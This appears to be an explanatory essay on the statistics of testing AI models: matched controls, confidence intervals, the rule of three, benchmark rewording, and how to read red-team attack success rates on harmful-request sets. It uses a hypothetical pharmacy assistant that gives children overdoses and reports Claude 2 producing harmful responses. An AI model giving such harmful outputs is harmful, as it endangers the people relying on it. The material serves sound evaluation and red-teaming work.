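The tester has to start with a guess about why the assistant failed on the prompt. She guesses that it treats pounds as kilograms. This is a good guess to test because it also predicts the size of the error, a dose about 2.2 times the maximum. Other guesses fit the same failure. The assistant may be unreliable about paracetamol, any number above 40, or questions that contain the phrase "at one time".

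She lists six medicines, 30 weights and ten wordings, which gives 1,800 possible questions. She draws 40 of them at random, leaving out the original, and writes each one twice, once with the weight in pounds and once with it converted to kilograms. "My daughter weighs 33 pounds" and "my daughter weighs 15 kilograms" call for almost the same dose. The kilogram version is a *matched control*, an input that lacks the suspected cause and is otherwise as similar as possible. She decides in advance what will count as a failure, then sends each of the 80 prompts in a new conversation.

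Suppose that only the pounds version gets an overdose in 14 pairs, only the kilogram version does in one, both do in one, and neither does in 24. The 25 pairs in which both versions had the same result can't show whether the unit matters. If the unit made no difference, the overdose in each of the other 15 pairs would be equally likely to occur in either version. The chance of it occurring in the pounds version in at least 14 of them would be 16/2^15, or 1 in 2,048.

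She can now make a claim about prompts she never sent, because she drew the 40 at random. Among the 1,800 questions on her list, giving the weight in pounds makes an overdose more likely. She can't claim that the assistant always fails on pounds, since 25 of the 40 pounds versions passed. Her result also doesn't cover questions in Spanish or medicines that weren't on the list.

When she changes pounds to kilograms, she can keep either the child's weight or the number the same, but not both. She kept the weight, so the pounds version always has the larger number, and an assistant that makes mistakes with large numbers would have produced a similar result. She therefore needs another control with the same number, such as "44 kilograms". An assistant that makes mistakes with large numbers should fail there too, while one that ignores the unit should answer 660 milligrams, which is correct for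 that weight.

The doses are also evidence. If most of the overdoses are about 2.2 times the maximum, the guess about kilograms looks right. If they vary widely, pounds still cause trouble, but probably for some other reason.

A tester who tries many suspected causes will find some that seem to matter only by chance. If none of 20 suspected causes is real and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, she should expect about one false alarm. Any cause that stands out therefore needs a second test on new prompts. Those prompts should differ in more than wording, because 40 rephrasings of a question about one child are closer to one test than to 40. After the developer claims a fix, the tester can check it with another 40 questions from the list, since a filter for the original prompt won't catch them.

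### A search that rechecked its failures

In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied much of this routine to world models, which are programs that predict how an environment will change in response to actions. Robots and game-playing systems use them to plan. In the team's task, *natural-input failure discovery*, the searcher has a limited number of tries to find valid, ordinary inputs on which the predictions go badly wrong. The searcher then checks whether the predictions still go wrong under new conditions.

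The main tests used PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block towards a goal. An input gives the starting positions of the agent and the block, and the position of the goal. The largest experiment had 12,016 valid inputs, and each search could try 64 of them. An input's score was the average of the four largest prediction errors from simulations with eight random seeds, with a deduction for runs in which too little happened. The team's search method, BasinLens, uses a statistical model to estimate which inputs produce large errors, and also changes one field at a time in the worst inputs found so far. It found an input with a score of at least 1.60 in 54.7 percent of 64 searches, compared with 40.6 percent for a standard search method and 10.9 percent for random search. The difference between BasinLens and the standard method could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

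A search that keeps the inputs with the worst scores will tend to keep some that scored badly by chance. To check for this, the team ran a separate experiment with 576 possible inputs and retested 24 of the selected ones on 16 new seeds. Their average error was 1.311, about 11% higher than the 1.186 for the environment's default starting position. The failures did reappear, but the gap is small and the comparison is with a single default input.

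The test of nearby inputs gave a much clearer result. Shi and colleagues took eight high-scoring inputs from a set of 3,510 and moved one field at a time to the next value on its grid. On new seeds, the resulting neighbourhoods had an average error of 1.252, compared with 0.608 for neighbourhoods around inputs with middling scores and 0.546 for those around random inputs. By the paper's definition, each neighbourhood includes the input at its centre, which raises the first figure a little. In the significance test, the team rightly counted each neighbourhood as a single case, since neighbours of the same failure are likely to fail together.

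The team also tested one factor alone by moving only the agent's starting position, with the block and the goal left in place, and comparing the predictions on 64 paired seeds. The predicted final distance between block and goal, expressed as a ratio where higher is worse, rose from 0.941 to 1.110 on average and was higher in 98.4 percent of the pairs. In another environment, TwoRooms, a change of starting position raised the error in the predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The error of the tool that reads positions out of the model rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, so it can't explain the jump. Testers of chatbots need a similar check on their judges, in case the suspected cause affects the judge and not the model.

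None of this shows how often such failures happen in use. As the team writes, "Validity does not imply prevalence." The environment accepts these starting positions, but a robot might never encounter them. The 10.9 percent for random search is a share of searches, not of inputs.

PushT inputs have fields with ordered values, so "one step away" has a clear meaning that it lacks in free text. The tester's list of medicines, weights and wordings gives her prompts a similar structure. She can change one field at a time and measure how far the failure extends, though in both cases the measurement doesn't guarantee how untested inputs will behave.

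### Test sets made only of failures

Published claims about kinds of input often rest on much weaker designs. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) collected examples of researchers understating what language systems could do. Those systems are now old, but people still make the same mistakes.

Researchers build an *adversarially collected test set* by asking people to write questions while a model answers them live, and keeping the questions the model gets wrong. The model therefore scores zero on the set by construction. Bowman observes that anyone can build such a set for any model that makes any errors. An assistant that fails on one question in ten and an assistant that fails on one in ten million would both score zero on a set of their own failures, though the better assistant's set would take much longer to collect.

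Other models' scores on the set are also hard to interpret. A model similar to the one people wrote the questions against will tend to do badly, however capable it is. A very different model may do well even if it is worse overall, because nobody looked for its mistakes. Careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority about the right answer, so a researcher could even build a set on which a person scores zero by collecting only those cases.

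These sets are good for finding weak points, but people have also used them to support generic claims. In 2020 Talmor and colleagues cited results on one such set, by Nie and colleagues, to support the claim that "LMs [language models] do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". The set can't support that claim, because it has no controls. If it consists only of questions that a model got wrong, the model fails on every question in it, with or without a negation. To find out whether negation matters, someone would have to write pairs of sentences with and without a "not", and keep every pair whatever the model answers.

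### Old failures and newer models

Bowman also found researchers citing the failures of old systems as if they were failures of current ones. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that automatically adding text to passages could fool reading-comprehension systems without fooling people. This task is usually scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The best system in the 2017 study scored 81 on the ordinary questions and 39 on one of the altered sets. BERT, from 2018, scored 87 and 64, and XLNet, from 2019, scored 89 and 69.

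By 2019 the gap between ordinary and altered questions had shrunk from 42 points to 20. But in 2020 Linzen cited the 2017 result, which was about systems the field had already replaced, to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Other authors made similar statements.

This happens partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman drew ten papers at random from those analysing pretrained language models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Anyone reviewing the literature would then compare the newest models' successes with older models' failures. The difference can be large. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96 percent.

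Bowman concludes that there was no reason to expect current systems to fail in the same ways as the 2017 systems. I would not go quite that far, since XLNet still lost 20 points on the altered passages.

 The old result was a good reason to run the same test on newer models, though it couldn't predict their scores.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A more recent argument involved several of these problems at once. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks,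 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists. The team analysed 25 answers per model at each size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle. The team concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks. It thus attributed the errors on one kind of input, large puzzles, to a failure of reasoning.

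Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the model Claude Opus largely wrote, objected to both parts. Some of the puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across with a boat for three, so every solver scores zero on those puzzles. Others needed answers longer than the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle and reported very high accuracy, but admitted running too few trials for a firm result.

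In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But most of the failures had occurred on smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached the length limit. On River Crossing, they mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. In a corrected comment, Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well below the length limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short because they misjudged how much room they had. That could explain incomplete lists of moves, but it hardly explains illegal moves near the beginning.

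Two replications also provide evidence against length as the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached that limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still had trouble at around eight disks.

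In their River Crossing tests on solvable puzzles, by contrast, with ten trials each, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It had little difficulty with the small puzzles that use a boat for two, though the models in the Apple study had mostly failed on the larger of these, which has three pairs. So "large River Crossing puzzles" was the wrong description of the inputs that cause failures, at least for this model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the hard cases are those with very few valid solutions.

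The two sides also disagreed about the cause. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They took this as further evidence of a weakness in reasoning, since the models couldn't follow the steps they were given. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three models a simple rule for each move, and accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew. But they argue that because the rule left nothing to work out, the decline came from an accumulation of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

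Small errors can produce what looks like a collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it completes eight disks 77 percent of the time, ten disks 36 percent and twelve disks 2 percent. But Raju and Netrapalli report that a formula with independent errors fits their data poorly, so they use one in which errors build up over the length of the task. That second formula fits most of their eight tasks well but fails completely for one model on ordinary addition. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate wouldn't predict. The evidence that long lists of moves cause failures is much better than the evidence for either explanation.

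A different set-up can avoid the failure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves. Each call to a language model made a single move, given the strategy and the current position, and the system corrected errors along the way. This doesn't contradict the Apple results, which came from one model writing one long answer.

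Later models still have limits on these puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50 percentage points beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle. They read such abrupt drops as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, but the calculation above shows that a small constant error rate can also produce an abrupt drop. Even these models are no longer the newest, so someone who wants to know whether a current model can list the moves for eight disks should run that puzzle on it several times, which is inexpensive, instead of citing either side of the 2025 dispute.

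## What a failure rate on a test set says about untested inputs

One overdose in 520 prompts is a failure rate of 0.19 percent on those prompts. Whether that rate applies to the questions customers will type next year depends on how the tester chose the 520. If she drew them at random in the right way, she can put limits on the failure rate for questions she never tried, even if she doesn't know why the assistant fails.

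### How a random sample reaches untested inputs

Suppose the chain has run a chat service staffed by pharmacists and has kept several million customer questions on file. The tester draws 520 of them at random, sends each to the assistant once, and finds one overdose. The distribution D now has a concrete meaning, which is "pick a question from the file at random". Every draw has the same probability p of ending in an overdose, and no draw affects another. (If replies to the same prompt vary, p is the average elicitation probability over D.) Under these conditions, the chance of exactly k failures in n draws is

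C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n draws fail.

This formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs, so a random sample of 520 prompts is as informative about 10^50 prompts as about a million. For the same reason, a pollster needs about as many people to survey India as to survey Belgium.

The tester knows k and n and wants p, so she has to use the formula in reverse. The standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. It also gave the earlier range for one overdose in 100 samples of a single prompt. The lower end is the p at which k or more failures would have a chance of only 2.5 percent, and the upper end is the p at which k or fewer would. For one failure in 520, the two equations are

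1 − (1 − p)^520 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.005 percent, and

(1 − p)^520 + 520 · p · (1 − p)^519 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 1.07 percent.

In a million further questions from the same distribution, the chain should therefore expect between 49 and 10,700 overdoses. The "95 percent" means that if many testers each drew a sample and computed an interval this way, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true p.

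If p is the failure rate per query, the chance of at least one failure in N further queries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows this chance for p at both ends of the interval and at the best single estimate, 1 in 520.

| Further queries | p = 0.005% | p = 0.19% | p = 1.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 18% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

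A chain that expects 100,000 questions a year can be almost sure of at least one overdose, even at the low end of the range, but it can't tell from this test whether to expect five or a thousand.

Intervals this wide also make it hard to tell whether a new version is better than the old one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research lab of the security company APIsec, calculates how often a test would detect a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With 520 prompts, the number in a widely used list of harmful requests, AdvBench, the test would detect it 22.6 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each version.

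All of this assumes that the draws are independent and come from the distribution the claim is about. Real test sets often violate both conditions. The tester must also count every draw, including any she would like to dismiss as a fluke.

### Many wordings of a few questions

A new product usually has no file of customer questions, so testers write their own. Suppose the pharmacy's tester writes about 20 questions and has a program reword each one about 25 times, for about 520 in all. An assistant that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the other wordings of that question too, so the 520 results contain less information than 520 independent ones would.

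Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If m is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the *effective sample size* is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

When ρ is 0, results for two wordings of one question are no more alike than results for any two prompts, and the effective sample size is the full number of prompts. All wordings of a question pass or fail together when ρ is 1, so the tester has in effect run about 20 tests. Even a weak correlation shrinks the effective sample considerably. With groups of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.8.

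Adding more wordings soon stops helping. With 20 questions and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size can't exceed 200, even if the program produces a million rewordings. The tester would learn much more from 520 different questions, each asked in one wording.

Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size such as 153 into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which applies to a whole number of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from group to group. But fitting this model requires an estimate of ρ, and a test with one failure provides almost no information about it. The tester would have to take a value from a larger test, or report how her interval changes over a range of plausible values of ρ.

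### Four prompts out of 328

A single count can hide two different failure rates when prompts are grouped together. Anthropic's 2023 test of its model Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts is an example. According to Kaur's account of the model card, the document that describes the model and its tests, four of the prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

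But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the count of four refers to prompts. Kaur points out that nobody can work out the share of harmful *responses* from the card. If a prompt counted as soon as one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.22 percent of the total. If Anthropic used some other rule, such as an average over the five, even those limits don't hold.

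Which rate matters depends on the threat model. The rate per response applies to someone who sends a harmful request once and accepts the first response, while the rate per prompt is closer to the right one for someone who presses "regenerate" four times. Anthropic also could not have treated the 1,640 responses as independent, because failures were concentrated on particular prompts. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt went wrong.

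The detail about five responses is easily lost. Gizmodo reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response in four of more than 300 cases, which sounds like one response per case. Anthropic's post announcing the model, *Claude 2*, described the test prompts as "a large representative set of harmful prompts". A set can only be representative of some larger population, such as the harmful requests users actually send, and the interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent applies to new prompts only if the 328 test prompts resemble a random draw from that population.

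### When customers differ from the test

The test prompts come from a distribution Q, and the prompts in actual use come from a distribution P. The tester's interval estimates the failure rate under Q, and it puts no limit on the rate under P without some assumption that links the two distributions.

Suppose her file comes from a country where nearly everyone weighs children in kilograms, one question in a thousand mentions pounds, and the assistant fails only on the questions that mention pounds. The failure rate under Q is 0.1 percent. If the chain then opens a website in the United States, where 95 percent of the questions mention pounds, the failure rate under P is 95 percent. A larger sample from Q would make her estimate of the 0.1 percent more precise, but it would not move that estimate closer to 95 percent.

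If no prompt is more than c times as common under P as under Q, the failure rate under P is at most c times the rate under Q. With c = 10, the upper limit of 1.07 percent becomes 10.7 percent. This bound is hard to use with free text because customers will type many prompts that had no chance of appearing in the test, and no finite c covers those.

Testers more often assume that the failure rate for each *kind* of question stays the same and only the mix changes. Suppose the assistant fails on 4 percent of questions that mention pounds and 0.1 percent of the rest. If 5 percent of questions mention pounds, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.3 percent. If 60 percent mention pounds, the same assistant fails about 2.4 percent of the time, eight times as often. The chain can do this calculation for any country once it has enough tests of each kind, but it still has to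 assume that Americans' questions about pounds are no harder than the ones in the file.

Kaur tried to measure how far two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity of 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. A second method, based on a neural network's representation of the sentences, gave 0.19 and 0.055.

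This result is unsurprising, since we would expect a list of requests for bomb recipes to differ from everyday chat. Kaur acknowledges that it does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble what real attackers send, which is the comparison that matters for claims about misuse. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with. Textual similarity is also only a rough guide to failure rates, as "44 pounds" and "44 kilograms" show.

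Attackers cause a further problem because they look for prompts that make the model fail and then share them, rather than drawing prompts at random. If a prankster posts the question about the 44-pound child on a popular forum, it may go from one question in a million to one in a hundred overnight, and the failure rate will rise with it.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Published attack success rates rarely come from a random sample of real use, and it's often unclear what they are supposed to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues propose treating each one as an estimate of an underlying *attack success probability*. They use "threat model" broadly to cover the success criterion, the distribution of goals, and the conditions, such as whether the attacker can tune the attack on the target model itself. A team has to specify all of these to define the probability. It also needs a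 rule for combining several tries at the same goal into one verdict.

A comparison between two success rates has to meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the two underlying probabilities would make sense even if we knew both exactly. *Measurement validity* means that the measured rates are good estimates of those probabilities. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would be incoherent even with perfect data on a million patients.

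Rates often fail the first condition because of the rule for combining tries. The *one-shot* rate is the chance that a single reply succeeds. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment with 100 requests, raising the temperature mostly left this rate near 0.2 but increased the rate of at least one success in 49 tries.

Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. The first always answers the same 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80. The second answers every request with probability 0.2. Both have a one-shot rate of 0.2. With 49 tries per request, the first still answers only 20, while the second answers practically all 100, since 1 − 0.8^49 is above 0.9999. Raising the temperature made the real model more like the second, and also lowered the chance of success for many requests.

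The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of attack. With one reply per request and no attack, an earlier study reported a success rate of 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat on 160 requests. On the same model and requests, Chouldechova and colleagues reached their 0.83 by allowing 50 replies per request. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The 0.31 is closer to the risk from someone who tries once, and the 0.83 to the risk from someone who tries 50 times.

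Tuning an attack on the same requests used to score it also tends to make its success rate too high as an estimate for other requests. Suppose a team tries 20 prompt templates on 50 requests and reports the best one. If every template has a true success rate of 0.3 and their results are independent, the best of the 20 will still score about 0.42 on average, because the team has picked the luckiest. To estimate how well that template works on other requests, the team has to score it on requests it didn't use to choose the template.

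Even a coherent comparison can be invalid. The requests may not represent the intended goals. One set of "harmful" prompts, for example, includes questions about dating apps. The judge may also make different mistakes on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success probability of 0.5, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The expected measured rates are still 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge's errors on the second model lean towards false alarms. In one published comparison, a rule-based judge found that an attack worked on 24 percent of requests to Claude Haiku and 40 percent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put the figures at 64 and 36 percent, which reverses the order.

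Comparisons between subjects are even weaker. If a model answers 80 percent of the requests about adult content and 30 percent of those about hate speech, it may be laxer about adult content, or whoever wrote the list may have made those requests milder. The comparison would be meaningful if both sets came from real user requests, since the two rates would then describe how often the model complies with users on each subject.

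### Claims about the benchmark's own items

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things a benchmark score might mean. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed questions, and *generalized accuracy*, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of the report, is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

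The failure rate on the tested prompts and the failure rate on questions in general have different margins of error. If the pharmacy's tester sends each of her 520 prompts 100 times, she will know the assistant's failure rate on those prompts very precisely. Her uncertainty about other questions will hardly shrink, because most of it comes from which 520 questions happened to be on the list. If a team treats all 52,000 replies as independent when it computes the margin of error for a claim about the assistant in general, the range it reports will be far too narrow.

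One method Keller and colleagues use to estimate generalized accuracy is a generalized linear mixed model. Such a model typically treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a population of difficulties, so it can separate variation between questions from variation between replies. But the statistics can't establish that the test questions resemble untested ones. If a benchmark's creators collected whatever questions they could find, or kept the ones that earlier models got wrong, the score strictly describes only the questions in the test set. The same is true if the developer trained the model on those questions, because the model may have memorised the answers.

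Researchers can test inputs slightly different from those in a test set by rewording its questions. If the original wording is just one of many that the question writers could equally well have chosen, a model should score about the same on the others. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared 34 models' original scores with their scores on 1,000 samples of reworded questions. Some models scored higher on the original wording, as one would expect if they had seen the questions in training. Older benchmarks, which have had more time to leak into training data, tended to have more such models, but the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

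*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also found that accuracy fell on reworded science questions. That study covered only two models with about 7 billion parameters. Models of that size also did the rewording, so some of the drop may come from rewordings that changed the question or made it harder to understand.

A model's performance on single questions can vary a great deal even when its average score holds steady. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that evaluations need a theory of what a capability is, tested seven small open models on eight benchmarks with 20 variants of each question. The expected gap between a model's estimated accuracy and its performance on a new question or wording was 10 to 50 percentage points. A customer who asks one question in one wording faces that variation, which the average score smooths out. Averaging over the 20 variants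 made the estimates more precise and revealed a difference between two Qwen models that didn't show up on the original questions.

People often use benchmarks only to rank models, and a ranking could stay the same when the questions are reworded, even if every score fell. The evidence on this is mixed. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks and found that swapping words for synonyms hurt performance more than changing the sentence structure. Both changed the rankings, especially on the more complex tasks. Scores fell more for larger models than for small ones on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but less on the other two benchmarks.

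*Brittlebench* (2026) used a rank correlation to measure how much changes to the prompt altered the ranking of models. The correlation is 1 when the order stays the same and around 0 when the new order is unrelated to the old. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the four kinds of paraphrase gave correlations between 0.80 and 0.89. Correlations were lower for changes to line breaks (0.63) and quotation marks (0.67). With worked examples, the correlations for paraphrases rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. So paraphrasing mostly preserves the broad order, but a lead of one place means little. Models with nearly equal scores can also swap places by chance rather than because of the wording.

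All these studies reword existing questions, so the new items stay close to the old ones. There is less evidence about how scores carry over to real work. In a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University described testing 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They called their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of field reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, do worse in deployment than on benchmarks.

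In July 2026 NIST announced a programme to test models on data that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside researchers and domain experts can contribute the datasets. Keeping the questions secret should prevent developers from training on them, deliberately or by accident. But a secret list of medical questions written by three pharmacists is still only a sample of what those pharmacists thought to ask. A pharmacy chain that wants a failure rate for its own customers will have to use questions from those customers.

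## What follows when testing finds no failure

Suppose none of the tester's 520 prompts had produced an overdose. The chain could tell its customers different things depending on how she chose the prompts. If she drew them at random from the file of customer questions, the result puts an upper limit on how often the assistant fails on questions like those. If she was trying to provoke an overdose, the result sets no such limit, and how much it shows depends on how good she is at finding overdoses.

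### The rule of three

For a random sample, the limit takes a few lines to work out. If each question has probability p of ending in an overdose, and the draws are independent, the chance that all n questions pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

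p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* For 520 prompts the rule gives 0.58 percent, and the exact equation gives 0.57 percent, or one in 174. (This bound is one-sided. The two-sided interval that ran up to 1.07 percent for one failure in 520 would run up to 0.71 percent for none.)

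An assistant that fails more than 0.57 percent of the time would pass all 520 prompts less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that this assistant is below the 0.57 percent limit also depends on what people had reason to believe about it before the test. For a chain that expects 100,000 questions a year, the limit still allows up to 574 overdoses. The limit is higher if many of the prompts are rewordings of each other, and it doesn't cover customers whose questions differ from those in the file.

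The upper bound also depends on how many real failures the judge catches. If it catches a share t of them, the chance that a prompt leads to a flag is p·t, and the upper bound on p becomes 0.57 percent divided by t. With the sensitivities that Gao measured (0.06 to 0.65), 520 prompts with no flags would give an upper bound between 0.9 and 9.6 percent.

### How often a flawed assistant passes

An assistant that overstates the dose once in 1,000 questions would produce about 100 overdoses a year for this chain. It would pass a test of 520 random questions 59 percent of the time, since 0.999^520 is 0.59. Kaur calls such a pass *false certification*. The table shows how quickly its probability rises as failures get rarer.

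| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts all pass | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The last column gives the number of prompts a test needs, which is about 3/p by the rule of three, so a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many prompts. The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Nearly all are large enough for a failure rate of 1 percent, but none is large enough for 0.1 percent.

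Repeating a test until it finds no failure makes false reassurance more likely. Suppose the assistant fails on 0.6 percent of questions. After each test that finds a failure, the developer makes a change that has no effect on that rate, then tries 520 new questions. Each test has only a 4.4 percent chance of finding no failure, but the chance that at least one of 20 tests finds none is 59 percent. Someone who sees only the test that found no failure can't tell how many tests came before it.

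Readers often can't even work out the bound. In nine documents from developers of leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### How far a clean result should shift a belief

Kaur compares two hypotheses about the failure rate to work out how much a clean result should change anyone's mind, which an upper bound does not show. Suppose the chain's developer has tried to halve a failure rate of 1 percent, and nobody knows whether it worked. If the rate is still 1 percent, 520 random prompts all pass with probability 0.54 percent. If it is now 0.5 percent, they all pass with probability 7.4 percent. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second, or 0.073. As with a judge's flag, the odds are multiplied by this ratio, so even odds that the repair failed become about 1 to 14.

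If p is the higher rate and the lower one is r times p, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77, which changes even odds only to 1 to 1.3. At these rates a clean test is hardly any evidence of a repair, though the same result is strong evidence at the higher rates.

How small the ratio needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If launching an unsafe assistant would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, the chain should launch only when the odds that the assistant is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, it takes 915 prompts without a failure to reach that threshold if an unsafe assistant fails on 1 percent of prompts and a safe one on 0.5 percent. It takes 9,204 if the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, and 92,097 if they are 0.01 and 0.005 percent.

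Kaur also derives a boundary below which clean results are nearly useless. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, no clean result can halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur presents this as an impossibility theorem, but it assumes a budget of 100,000 prompts. A developer who could send ten million independent prompts, and judge all the replies accurately, would lower the boundary a hundredfold. Even that developer would need some other kind of evidence about failures much rarer than the new boundary.

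### A clean result against one failure

Kaur's most surprising claim is that when failures are common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The probability of exactly one failure in n prompts is n · p · (1 − p)^(n − 1), so the likelihood ratio for one failure is

(1/r) · [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n − 1).

When r is one half, the failure doubles the odds of the higher rate, and the 519 passes then lower them. The table compares the two results.

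| Higher rate (the lower rate is half of it) | 520 passes | 519 passes and one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

The two results are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), which is 0.133 percent for these values. When p is higher, the clean result is stronger.

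The arithmetic is right, but it supports less than it seems to. In the first two rows, both results favour the lower rate. An assistant that fails 1 percent of the time should have failed about five times in 520, so a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. The clean result "outweighs" the failure there only in the sense that it is stronger evidence for that same rate. The two results favour different rates, with the clean one stronger, only when the higher rate is between 0.133 and 0.267 percent.

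The comparison also depends on the choice of hypotheses. If the lower rate is a hundredth of the higher one instead of half, the two results become equally strong at about 0.45 percent. As the lower rate approaches zero, 1/r grows without limit, and at zero one failure outweighs any number of passes. For example, a single confirmed overstatement refutes the chain's promise that the assistant *never* overstates a dose.

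Kaur recognises this elsewhere in the paper. When the question is whether a model can produce an output at all, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the finding is a false positive, and a clean result changes almost nothing. But the abstract states that a clean benchmark can outweigh "a single reproduced failure", and the calculation behind that claim doesn't depend on whether anyone reproduced the failure. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that enough passes can cancel a confirmed failure.

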